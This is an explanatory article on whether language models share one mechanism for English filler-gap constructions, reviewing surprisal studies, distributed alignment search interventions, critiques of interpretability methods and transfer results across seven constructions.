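# Shared mechanisms for English filler-gap constructions in language models

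## Filler-gap dependencies and why a shared mechanism is in question

A filler-gap dependency is a grammatical link between a word or phrase and an empty position elsewhere in the sentence. In "I know who the man liked", the verb "liked" needs an object but nothing follows it, and English speakers understand "who" as that object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "liked" the gap. A sentence with only one of them is ungrammatical, as in "I know that the man liked", which has a gap but no filler, and "I know who the man liked the boy", which has a filler but no gap. Many words can come between the filler and the gap, as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

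Questions, relative clauses and several other English constructions (sentence patterns with their own form and use) contain such a link, and linguists have long asked whether one piece of grammar accounts for them all. The same question now arises for language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from text without built-in rules of grammar. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven constructions and found a largely shared mechanism inside the models. The examples below follow their sentence templates.

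| Construction | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded wh-question after "know" | I know who the man liked (gap). | The question is the object of "know" |
| Embedded wh-question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (gap). | Without a filler, the clause begins with "if" |
| Matrix wh-question | Who did the man like (gap)? | The question stands alone, and "did" comes before the subject |
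| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked (gap) was late. | The clause narrows down a noun |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (gap). | "It was" puts one phrase in focus |
| Pseudo-cleft | What the man built (gap) was the chair. | The wh-clause is the subject of "was" |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (gap). | The filler is a full noun phrase, with no wh-word |

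### One dependency or several

Many theories of syntax treat these patterns as one dependency. Noam Chomsky's 1977 essay *On Wh-Movement* traced questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalization to a single operation, which moves a phrase to the front of its clause and leaves a gap. Theories without movement similarly unified the patterns. In Gerald Gazdar's phrase structure grammar of the early 1980s, the information that a noun phrase is missing passes up the sentence's tree, node by node, from the gap to the filler. Ronald Kaplan and Joan Bresnan linked the filler and the gap through a separate layer of grammatical functions, such as subject and object.

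Much of the case for a shared mechanism rests on limits that the constructions share. A filler normally cannot move out of certain structures, called islands, such as the relative clause in the ungrammatical "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried today". *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (Howitt, Nair and colleagues, 2024) gives parallel examples in which the same island blocks a cleft, a topicalization and a wh-question.

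Other linguists stress what is particular to each pattern. Boguraev and colleagues cite Peter Culicover's *Syntactic Nuts* (1999) and Jonathan Ginzburg and Ivan Sag's *Interrogative Investigations* (2001) on the idiosyncrasies of wh-words and clefts. The table shows some of these idiosyncrasies, such as the "did" of matrix questions, which a learner of English has to pick up separately under any theory. But a grammar can include such facts alongside a general rule, so the disagreement is largely about how much the general rule explains. A language model, too, could handle these patterns partly with a shared mechanism and partly with separate ones.

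### Language models and the wh-licensing score

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable, and that text has no labels marking fillers or gaps.

Most current models are Transformers. A Transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it at each of its layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The model computes its prediction from the vector that leaves the last layer. Most of the early work on filler-gap dependencies used an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which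 reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward.

To find out whether a network has learned the dependency, researchers usually start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, compared surprisal across four versions of a sentence, crossing the presence of a filler with the presence of a gap:

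| | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | (a) I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | (b) I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. |
| Gap | (c) I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | (d) I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

Sentences (b) and (c) are ungrammatical. If S stands for surprisal, measured just after the gap or summed from there to the end of the clause, the wh-licensing score is

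(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c)).

The first difference should be positive, because an ordinary object is out of place after "what". The second should be negative, because "what" makes the gap legitimate. If the filler adds 2 bits in the sentences without a gap and removes 2 bits in the sentences with one, the score is 4 bits, about the size that *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (Wilcox, Levy and Futrell, 2019) gives as typical for simple object gaps. A score of zero means that the model's predictions do not link the filler to the gap. A human-like model should also score zero inside an island.

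Wilcox and colleagues found clearly positive scores in two LSTMs for gaps in subject, object and indirect-object position, and adding words between filler and gap reduced the scores only slightly. A model that only counts five-word sequences scored exactly zero. The LSTMs also respected some islands but not others. Chaves (2020), in *What Don't RNN Language Models Learn About Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, disputed the interpretation of these results and conjectured that the networks had learned surface regularities of the training text.

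The score also has a weakness, because it adds together two things that a model can learn separately. Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019) therefore reported each half separately instead of the sum in *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models*. Howitt and colleagues later found that, on clefts with islands, an LSTM passed the combined test despite failing the half that concerns sentences without a gap.

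### Behavioural evidence on sharing

A good score on one construction does not show whether the model treats other constructions the same way. Before 2025, researchers mostly studied this by training a model further on one kind of sentence and looking for effects on another.

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted a method from experiments on people, who come to expect a sentence structure after seeing it several times. They took 75 trained LSTMs, trained each a little further on 20 sentences of one type, and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 sentences of another type with almost no content words in common. Training on one kind of relative clause lowered surprisal more on other kinds than on gapless sentences built from the same words, such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful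 country". The networks therefore seemed sensitive to whether a sentence had a gap. This sensitivity was weaker in networks originally trained on more text. Every gap in the experiment was in a relative clause, so the experiment did not test whether the sensitivity extends to questions or clefts.

Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020), in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize*, applied the same technique more widely, testing five LSTMs on eight sentence types, most of them islands. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, had already criticized the method because, in Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's summary, even models without syntax can produce similar patterns. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel therefore added a baseline that shuffled the words in the training sentences. Training on grammatical filler-gap sentences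 still lowered surprisal on ungrammatical ones, and vice versa, by more than training on the shuffled sentences did. They concluded that the networks have a general representation that a filler-gap dependency exists.

They found no such sharing for the constraints on the dependency. For two of the four constraints they tested, sentences that broke the constraint primed sentences that obeyed it more strongly than other sentences that obeyed it did. For the third, the sentences testing the constraint had less effect than unrelated filler-gap sentences. The fourth concerns fillers such as "which book", which people find easier to accept than a bare "what" in certain islands. These sentences did prime one another, but they all contained the word "which", and in a direct comparison the networks gave them higher surprisal than sentences with "what", the opposite of the human pattern. The positive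 half of the study also needs some caution, because nearly all its examples are matrix questions, so part of what the sentences share may be the form of a question.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, studied rarer patterns with two gaps. In a parasitic gap, a gap inside an island becomes acceptable because of another gap outside it, as in "Which report did you file without reading?" In across-the-board movement, one filler serves both halves of a coordination, as in "What did Alicia give to me and loan to you?" A learner with the right general grammar might be expected to learn these patterns from very few examples. Lan and colleagues found that networks trained on a corpus about the size of a child's input do not adequately approximate the human pattern. When they retrained one network on text with added examples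 of the two patterns, its performance improved considerably. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) later reported near-perfect accuracy on English parasitic gaps for GPT-4, a much larger model.

Howitt and colleagues tested whether filler-gap constructions share a representation by retraining an existing LSTM. They added 864 sentences to its 90 million tokens of Wikipedia training text. Half were clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought today") and half were similar sentences without gaps ("It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today"). They trained the network again from the start and tested it on wh-questions, clefts, topicalization and sentences such as "These snacks are tough to buy here". If the constructions shared a representation, the added clefts should have improved the network's performance on the others too. In simple sentences, the clefts made no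 significant difference to whether the network had the dependency in any construction. With islands, the network improved on clefts and got worse on the "tough" sentences. Howitt and colleagues concluded that the network learns each construction separately.

The results on the simple sentences are weak evidence for that conclusion. The original network already handled three of the four constructions, so only topicalization could go from failure to success. When Howitt and colleagues added 864 topicalization sentences instead, the network still learned only half of the dependency. A filler correctly made a gap less surprising, but it wrongly did the same for an ordinary object in the gap's place. If direct examples cannot teach a network topicalization, the failure of clefts to do so is weak evidence against sharing. The loss on "tough" sentences is harder to reconcile with a common mechanism.

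### The dispute over learnability

These experiments matter to linguists because they bear on the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. According to this argument, children end up knowing more about their language than an unbiased learner could learn from the speech around them, so they must start with some of that knowledge or a bias towards it. Filler-gap dependencies are a standard example because the gap is silent and island constraints rule out sentences that children do not hear.

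Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that the success of language models undermines strong claims of innateness. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, take a more moderate position. They accept that every learner needs an inductive bias, something beyond the data that makes it prefer one generalization to another, but they reject the inference that a learner can therefore entertain only a narrow range of grammars. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorize their training data and still generalize well, apparently because training favours simple solutions without ruling out others. They suggest that such a soft preference might fill the role that linguists gave to innate grammar.

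Researchers on the other side point to the quantity of training data. Lan and colleagues assume that a child hears about 11 million words a year. At that rate, the 90 million tokens used to train the Wikipedia model amount to 8 years of experience, and the training text of GPT-3, a large model from 2020, to some 10,300 years. They use the networks as stand-ins for a general learner, not as models of a child's mind, and reason that if a network fails on a natural corpus and improves on an enriched one, the natural corpus was probably too poor. They rightly call this support tentative, since nobody knows exactly what biases the networks have. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) study a model trained on child-scale text and also argue for language-specific biases, noting that children show sensitivity to the dependency by about 18 months.

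Futrell and Mahowald grant that models need orders of magnitude more text than children do, but they see no evidence that built-in linguistic structure would close the difference. They note that networks designed with tree structures learn somewhat more efficiently but remain far behind children. Lidz and Howitt (2026), in *LLMs are not children*, find the models' success too limited to explain either the character of human languages or the course of acquisition. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, go furthest and call the models "useless for linguistics". In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald object that critics too often treat today's models as if they only counted word strings, and today's research as the limit of what we can learn from models.

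A shared mechanism would bear on only part of this debate. If a network with no built-in grammar develops one, the abstraction can in principle be learned from text. This would not show that a child could learn it from a child's experience without further help.

### What output probabilities leave open

Nearly all the evidence above consists of probabilities that models assign to words, which are not enough to identify the mechanism. A network with one filler-gap mechanism and a network with seven separate ones could give the same probabilities for every test sentence. Probabilities also depend on much besides grammar, including how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald note that GPT-2, an early Transformer, gives the scrambled "Snails died the old" a higher probability (about 2⁻⁴⁹) than the well-formed "The ancient crustaceans expired" (about 2⁻⁵⁵), because the second has rarer words.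 Minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under study, remove much of that interference but still test one construction at a time.

Extra training tests the question more directly, but it also changes the network, possibly in many places at once. If surprisal then falls on a second construction, the cause may be a shared gap mechanism or some other similarity between the sentences. If surprisal does not fall, the mechanisms may be separate, or the extra examples may have been too few to have an effect.

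A more direct test leaves the network's weights unchanged and intervenes on the model's internal state. It takes the part of that state that carries the filler in one construction, puts it into a sentence of another construction, one with no filler, and checks whether the model now predicts a gap. The two camps largely agree that such interventions are valuable. Futrell and Mahowald call them promising, and Desai and Nair, who argue for language-specific biases, also use them.

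## How the intervention works and what its score measures

### Sentence templates and controls

Moving a filler from one sentence into another requires sentences whose words line up. Boguraev and colleagues therefore built all their sentences from one template, with slots for a prefix, a filler, an article, a noun, a verb and a label. The label is the continuation that makes the sentence grammatical. It is a full stop after "I know who the man liked" and "him" after the other half of the minimal pair, "I know that the man liked".

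The table shows four of the seven constructions and the two controls. Where cells have two entries, the first entries all belong to one sentence and the second entries to the other sentence in the pair. The extra words only keep the sentences grammatical, and no intervention is applied to them.

| Pattern | Prefix | Filler slot | Extra word | Article, noun, verb | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
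| Embedded question | I know | who / that | | the man liked | . / him |
| Matrix question | | Who / (nothing) | did | the man like | ? / him |
| Cleft | It was | the boy / clear | that | the man liked | . / the boy |
| Relative clause | The boy | who / and | | the man liked | was / him |
| Agreement control | The | boy / boys | that | the man liked | is / are |
| Verb control | | Once / Today | | some man ran / that boy liked | . / him |

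Each construction has four templates, which vary whether the filler is a person ("who the man liked") or a thing ("what the man built") and whether there are one or two clauses between filler and gap ("who the nurse said that the man liked" has two). Animacy changes the wh-word but should not change the structure, so a direction that works only when the filler is a person probably reflects the word "who" more than the construction. However, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that the person and thing conditions share some output tokens, so they are not fully independent.

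In the agreement control, the model must predict "is" or "are" after "The boy that the man liked" or "The boys that the man liked". It must again carry information from an early word past several others, in this case whether a noun is singular or plural. Both versions contain the same relative clause, so the filler-gap dependency does not vary. If a direction learned on clefts also changed the prediction of "is" or "are", it would probably serve long-distance links in general.

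The verb control tests a simpler explanation, that the learned direction just makes a full stop more likely and a pronoun less likely. "Once some man ran" can end there, while "Today that boy liked" needs an object, so the labels are the same as in an embedded question, but neither sentence has a filler. The control is most informative at the verb because the earlier words, though they also differ between the two sentences, do not help to predict the label. Swapping information at those earlier positions should have little effect whatever the direction does.

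### Swapping a single direction

Activation patching would be the simplest way to transplant a filler. It replaces the model's whole vector for a word with the vector from another sentence, and so carries over everything else that the vector holds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps only the value along one direction. Let **b** be the vector from the base sentence, **s** the vector from the source sentence at the same layer and position, and **a** a direction of length 1. The new vector is

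**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**.

The product **s**·**a** measures how far **s** extends along **a**. The formula replaces the base sentence's value along **a** with the source sentence's value and leaves the rest unchanged.

In a two-dimensional example, **a** = (0.6, 0.8), **b** = (1, 0) and **s** = (0, 2). Then **b**·**a** = 0.6 and **s**·**a** = 1.6, so the difference is 1 and the new vector is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). Its value along **a** is 1.6, the same as that of **s**. The part at right angles to **a** is (0.64, −0.48) both before and after the swap. The real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the swap changes them along only one direction.

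Training starts from a random direction **a**. For each training pair, the procedure runs the model on the source sentence and stores the vector at the chosen layer and position. It then runs the model on the base sentence, makes the swap at the same place, and lets the remaining layers compute a prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy −log p\*(y_s), where p\* is the probability after the swap and y_s is the source sentence's label. Gradient descent adjusts **a** to reduce this loss over all the pairs, while the model's weights stay frozen. For the pair above, training looks for the direction along which a swap makes the model continue "I know that the man liked" with a full stop.

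Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each combination of layer and position, from the filler onwards. For a one-clause template in a 24-layer model, that makes 96 directions per training set. Training all of them is necessary because the filler may be accessible at "who" in an early layer and only at "liked" in a later one.

Each training set contained 200 sentences plus the other half of each pair, 400 in all, so training covered both adding a filler and removing one. Single-construction training used sentences from one construction, while leave-one-out training used sentences from every construction except the one under test. Leave-one-out training is easier for some constructions than for others, since leaving out questions after "know" still leaves the very similar questions after "wonder".

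Boguraev and colleagues measured transfer by applying a direction learned on one set of constructions to sentence pairs from another. They used models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a series of open models all trained on the same text in the same order. The main results come from the smallest model, which they tested on 400 sentences per construction. They tested the larger two on 96 per construction to save computation. No test sentence appeared in the training set, but both sets came from the same templates.

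### From ODDS to a transfer score

The score for a swap comes from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of methods for finding directions that affect a model's grammatical behaviour. With p for probabilities before the swap, p\* for probabilities after it, and y_b and y_s for the labels of the base and source sentences, it is

ODDS = log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b) ].

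All four probabilities are for the next word of the base sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "I know that the man liked" the model gives "him" a probability of 0.20 and a full stop 0.02. After the swap, "him" has 0.05 and the full stop 0.25. The first ratio is 0.20/0.02 = 10 and the second is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so ODDS is the natural logarithm of their product, 50, or about 3.9. A score of zero means that the swap did not change the relative odds of the two words, and a negative score means that it shifted them in the wrong direction, here toward "him".

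A high score does not guarantee that the model's preferred word changes. If "him" were 1,000 times as likely as the full stop before the swap and twice as likely after it, ODDS would be about 6.2, but "him" would still be the more likely word. The score measures how far the swap moves the prediction, and whether the preferred word changes also depends on how strongly the model favoured it before the swap.

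Averaging over the test sentences gives one number for each layer and position. MAX ODDS is the highest of these averages over all layers at one position. Boguraev and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to find where the feature has its strongest effect. But MAX ODDS does not include which layer the maximum came from, so two constructions could have equally high values at the verb that come from different layers.

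To compare transfer across training sets, the researchers divided each MAX ODDS by the average MAX ODDS on the kind of sentences used in training. A normalized value of 1 means that the direction works as well on the new construction as on the ones it was trained on. Because ODDS is a logarithm, a value below 1 can understate how much smaller the effect on the odds themselves is. If a direction scores 8 on its own construction and 6 on another, the normalized value is 0.75. But a score of 8 multiplies the odds by about 3,000 and a score of 6 by about 400, roughly a seventh as much.

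### What a trained direction can fit

Boguraev and colleagues chose DAS partly because it had the strongest effects in CausalGym, where Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction across 29 grammatical tasks. In the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, DAS had an average score of 9.58, compared with 3.48 for a linear probe (a classifier trained to distinguish the two kinds of sentence by their vectors) and 0.02 for a random direction.

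DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the model's output. To find out how much this matters, Arora and colleagues replaced the correct labels with arbitrary ones. In a pronoun task, for instance, they replaced "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give". No model has a natural mechanism for such a rule, yet DAS still found directions that produced it. When they subtracted the score on the arbitrary task from the score on the real one, DAS fell to 2.99 in the same model, below the probe's 4.08. DAS also found some effect in a newly initialized model that had not been trained.

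A high score on the construction used for training is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. Transfer is stronger evidence, because a direction that relies on some peculiarity of clefts would not be expected to work on questions. The directions in the 2025 study did transfer, scoring well above both controls. The label is a full stop in four of the constructions, a question mark in one and "was" in two, so a direction that only raised the probability of a single token would not transfer to all of them.

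Restricting the intervention to one direction also limits what training can fit. The reason for the restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction, or a small set of directions, in its vectors. If the presence of a filler is a yes-or-no feature encoded this way, one direction should be enough to change it. But a one-dimensional swap may miss part of an encoding that is curved or needs several dimensions, in which case a low score would not show that the mechanism is absent.

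Dropping the restriction creates a worse problem. DAS belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, in which an algorithm counts as a description of a network if changes to the algorithm's variables match changes to the network's internal state. The match depends on a map between the variables and the internal state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. This is because the internal state still contains enough information to identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm itself. In their experiments, such maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task.

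The proof does not apply to linear maps, and an intervention on a single direction is a very restricted linear map. It can only shift a vector along a line, so the network's own computation must produce the rest of the effect. But restricting the intervention this way assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are not stored that way. The restriction also does not fully remove the problem of fitting, since DAS has effects even in the untrained Pythia model.

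### The "interpretability illusion"

A direction that reliably changes the output may not be one the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this can happen when a direction combines two unrelated ones. The first, called disconnected, differs between the two sentences but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second, called dormant, could change the output but has the same value in both sentences.

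Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector is disconnected and the second is dormant, with **b** = (0, 0) and **s** = (2, 0). Swapping either coordinate alone does not change the output, but swapping along the diagonal, **a** = (0.71, 0.71), does. The value of **s** along **a** is about 1.41, so the new vector is (1, 1). The difference in the disconnected coordinate, which has no effect on its own, has moved the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1, a value it had in neither sentence, and so activated a pathway that the model was not using.

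Makelov and colleagues reported a case of this illusion in GPT-2. If a sentence first mentions Mary and John together and then continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should complete it with "Mary". Using DAS, they found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. They consider such directions likely in the hidden activations of MLPs, because the weights that follow discard many dimensions of those activations and so leave plenty of disconnected directions. They consider the residual stream, where Boguraev and colleagues intervened, less prone to the illusion. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that further experiments confirmed as part of the model's own computation.

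Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including Potts, a co-author of the 2025 study, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and object that directions Makelov and colleagues accept also fail the test for an illusion. The test compares swapping along the full direction with swapping along only the part that the next layer reads. In a small network that copies its input through one hidden unit, swapping that unit should change the output from 1 to 5, and it does. Swapping along only the part that the next layer reads brings the output to just 1.8, so the obviously correct direction fails the test.

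Wu and colleagues also found the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction in the MLP gave the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on separate ones. The 2025 study meets these conditions, although Kumon and Yanaka later found that DAS generalized poorly to new vocabulary.

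The reply shows that the proposed test is too strict, but not that a model uses every direction DAS finds. Transfer cannot establish this either. Suppose a disconnected direction marks the presence of a filler in all seven constructions, and a dormant one makes the model expect the clause to end. Their combination would transfer across the constructions without affecting the controls, since the paired control sentences do not differ in whether they have a filler. The model would then have a shared representation of fillers but might not use it to predict gaps.

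### Interventions that leave the natural range

The dormant pathway is one case of a wider problem. A swap combines parts of two vectors and may produce a vector that no sentence would. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with vectors that all lie within a circle. If the circle is centered at the origin and has radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

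In a language model with 7 billion parameters, Grant and colleagues used a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They found that the vectors after the swap differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. Two other common methods also produced this divergence. If the divergence has no effect on later layers, it leaves most conclusions about what those layers compute intact, but it can make a false account of the mechanism look correct if it activates an otherwise unused pathway. Adding a penalty to the training of DAS reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but Grant and colleagues found no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

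*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) studies the harmful cases by creating them. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models, including two of the three Pythia models from the 2025 study. The pathways had no effect on the test sentences but could become active when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen could switch them off to measure how much a successful swap depended on them. They then trained DAS on the altered models for two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing a singular or plural verb. The table covers the planted pathways that push individual units outside their usual range. It gives the share of successful swaps in which these pathways supplied more than half of the model's preference for the new answer.

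| Model | Pronoun gender | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS often relies on a pathway that the model never uses on these sentences, if one is available and easier to exploit. This affects agreement less, probably because the models' natural signal for it is strong. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes on the gender task that relied on such a pathway from nearly all to under 5%.

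These pathways were artificial, so the percentages do not measure how often DAS goes wrong in practice. Liu and Chen therefore examined the same models without planted pathways, looking for successes that depended on later units going outside their usual range. These made up at most 0.8% of standard DAS's successes, and at most 0.2% in the two Pythia models, which suggests that this kind of failure is rare. But the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes from planted pathways that kept every unit within its usual range. It also covers only MLP units at the last word, so it would miss a hidden pathway through attention heads. This omission matters for fillers because information about "who" can reach "liked" only through attention.

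## Which constructions share the mechanism, and how strongly

Boguraev and colleagues found that a direction learned on six of the seven constructions had a large effect on the seventh. It should have had little effect if each construction had a separate mechanism. They sorted their scores into six groups. Four came from filler-gap sentences and differed in whether the construction was in the training set and whether the filler's animacy (person or thing) matched the training sentences. The other two were the agreement control and the verb control. All four filler-gap groups scored significantly higher than both controls at every position from the filler to the verb in one-clause sentences, and at nearly every position in two-clause sentences.

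To see what made transfer stronger or weaker, they fitted a regression to the MAX ODDS values at each position of the one-clause sentences. The regression allows for some constructions having higher scores overall. All coefficients except the two marked "n.s." are significant.

| | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.93 | 2.70 | 1.87 | 9.06 |
| Construction in training set | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.26 (n.s.) |
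| Matching animacy | 1.08 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 2.13 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 (n.s.) |

The regression codes each condition as 1 where it holds and −1 where it does not, so the difference between the two cases is twice the coefficient. At the verb, matching animacy adds 4.26 on average, which multiplies the effect on the odds by about 70. Having the construction in the training set adds 0.52, which multiplies it by about 1.7. Matching animacy also has the larger effect at the filler, where it adds 2.16 and having the construction in the training set adds 1.34.

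Adding up the coefficients gives the score that the regression predicts for each combination:

| Training and test sentences | Filler | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction in training set, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Construction held out, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training set, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Construction held out, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a direction works almost as well on a construction outside its training set as on one inside it. Even the lowest score at the verb, 6.8, corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 900. At the filler, a held-out construction gets about half the score of one in the training set, and the effect nearly disappears if the animacy also differs. The evidence for sharing is therefore strongest at the verb, the last word before the gap, where the model has to predict whether an object follows.

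How to interpret the small difference at the verb depends on what the training sets contained. The main text compares directions trained on a single construction with directions trained without it. But according to the appendix, the regression covers the leave-one-out training sets, each of which mixes several constructions. If so, a construction in the training set supplied only about a sixth of the sentences, which makes its small advantage over a held-out construction less surprising.

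### The animacy effect

A purely structural mechanism should transfer fully between fillers that refer to people and fillers that refer to things. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the loss in transfer may be a "lexical boost", an effect from priming experiments on people in which one sentence affects the next more strongly when the two share words.

Part of the effect could have a simpler explanation. Changing the animacy changes the verb as well as the filler, and in four of the seven constructions it also changes the pronoun that competes with the gap, from "him" to "it". A direction trained to make "him" less likely might have less effect on "it". In the other three constructions the competing word stays the same: "it" in pseudo-clefts, and "the" in clefts and topicalization, where only the first word of "the boy" or "the chair" counts. Comparing the two groups would help separate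 the explanations, but the published coefficients pool all seven constructions.

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, retested the same sentences on the same 1.4-billion-parameter model without learning a direction. They trained the model briefly on a single example with the wrong ending, such as "I know who the man liked him", and measured how far the error spread to other sentences. Their test sentences never used the same output words as the training example. To remove the effect of similar wording, they subtracted the spread to matching sentences without a filler, such as "I know that the man liked". Errors still spread more between sentences with the same animacy, by 0.42 on a log-odds scale. In their model trained on child-scale text, Desai and Nair also found an advantage of 0.67 in MAX ODDS for matching animacy. The output word is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect,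 though differences in filler and verb remain possible explanations.

### Source constructions and sink constructions

When held out, embedded questions and relative clauses gained noticeably less than other constructions did from directions learned on the rest. They might have largely separate mechanisms, or transfer might run mainly from them to the other constructions. To find out, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time and tested each on all the constructions.

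They treated the results as a network of constructions. The arrow from clefts to pseudo-clefts, for example, is weighted by the normalized MAX ODDS of the cleft direction on pseudo-clefts, averaged over the animacy conditions. They removed all arrows with weights below a threshold, then calculated each construction's out-degree centrality (the fraction of constructions its remaining arrows point to) and in-degree centrality (the fraction whose remaining arrows point to it). They repeated this for a range of thresholds, and the final score is the area under the curve of each centrality against the threshold.

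Suppose a construction has arrows to three others, with invented weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 leaves two arrows, so the out-degree centrality is two-thirds. If the thresholds run from zero to beyond the highest weight, the area under the curve of centrality against threshold equals the average weight, here 0.6. The score is then the average transfer out of a construction, or into it. A source construction has a high outgoing score, and a sink construction has a high incoming score.

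Pseudo-clefts were a strong sink construction, which is particularly clear in the network for the word "the". Neither control received much transfer. The scores were consistent across sentence positions and between one-clause and two-clause sentences.

However, both scores depend on more than shared structure. Because of the normalization, a direction that scores 12 on its own construction and 6 on another gets an arrow of weight 0.5, but one that scores 8 on its own construction gets 0.75 for the same 6. A construction can therefore look like a poor source construction because its direction works unusually well on the construction itself. A construction whose predictions are easy to shift will also look like a sink construction, whatever direction is applied. This may partly explain the results for pseudo-clefts. Rozner and Shain also found that errors spread more strongly from one pseudo-cleft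 to another than within any other construction.

Some constructions have the same output word after the gap, such as "was" in relative clauses and pseudo-clefts. Rozner and Shain point out that this overlap can raise transfer between particular pairs, and that the experiment did not control for it. The overlap could help explain why relative clauses transfer poorly, since only pseudo-clefts share their output word. It does not explain why pseudo-clefts receive so much transfer, since they share "was" only with relative clauses. With their own controls for wording, Rozner and Shain found some of the strongest links between questions and pseudo-clefts, in both directions. This supports a real similarity between the two but gives less support to the idea that transfer runs only one way.

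### Effects of linguistic similarity

Boguraev and colleagues expected better transfer between similar constructions. They defined similarity by four features: the type of filler, whether an auxiliary such as "did" comes before the subject (inversion), the kind of phrase that contains the construction, and whether the filler is at the front for discourse reasons, such as emphasis, or because the grammar requires it. The table also shows how many examples they found in a corpus of 16,622 English web sentences.

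| Construction | Count | Filler | Inversion | Containing phrase | Fronting for discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive relative clause | 504 | wh-word | No | Noun phrase | No |
| Embedded questions (both kinds) | 308 | wh-word | No | Verb phrase | No |
| Matrix question | 82 | wh-word | Yes | None | No |
| Cleft | 20 | Silent | No | Verb phrase | Yes |
| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | wh-word | No | None | Yes |
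| Topicalization | 6 | Full phrase | No | None | Yes |

A second regression estimated how much a match on each feature raises MAX ODDS. It used the same coding as before, so the differences are twice the coefficients.

| Matching feature | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of filler | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.28 (n.s.) | 0.53 (n.s.) |
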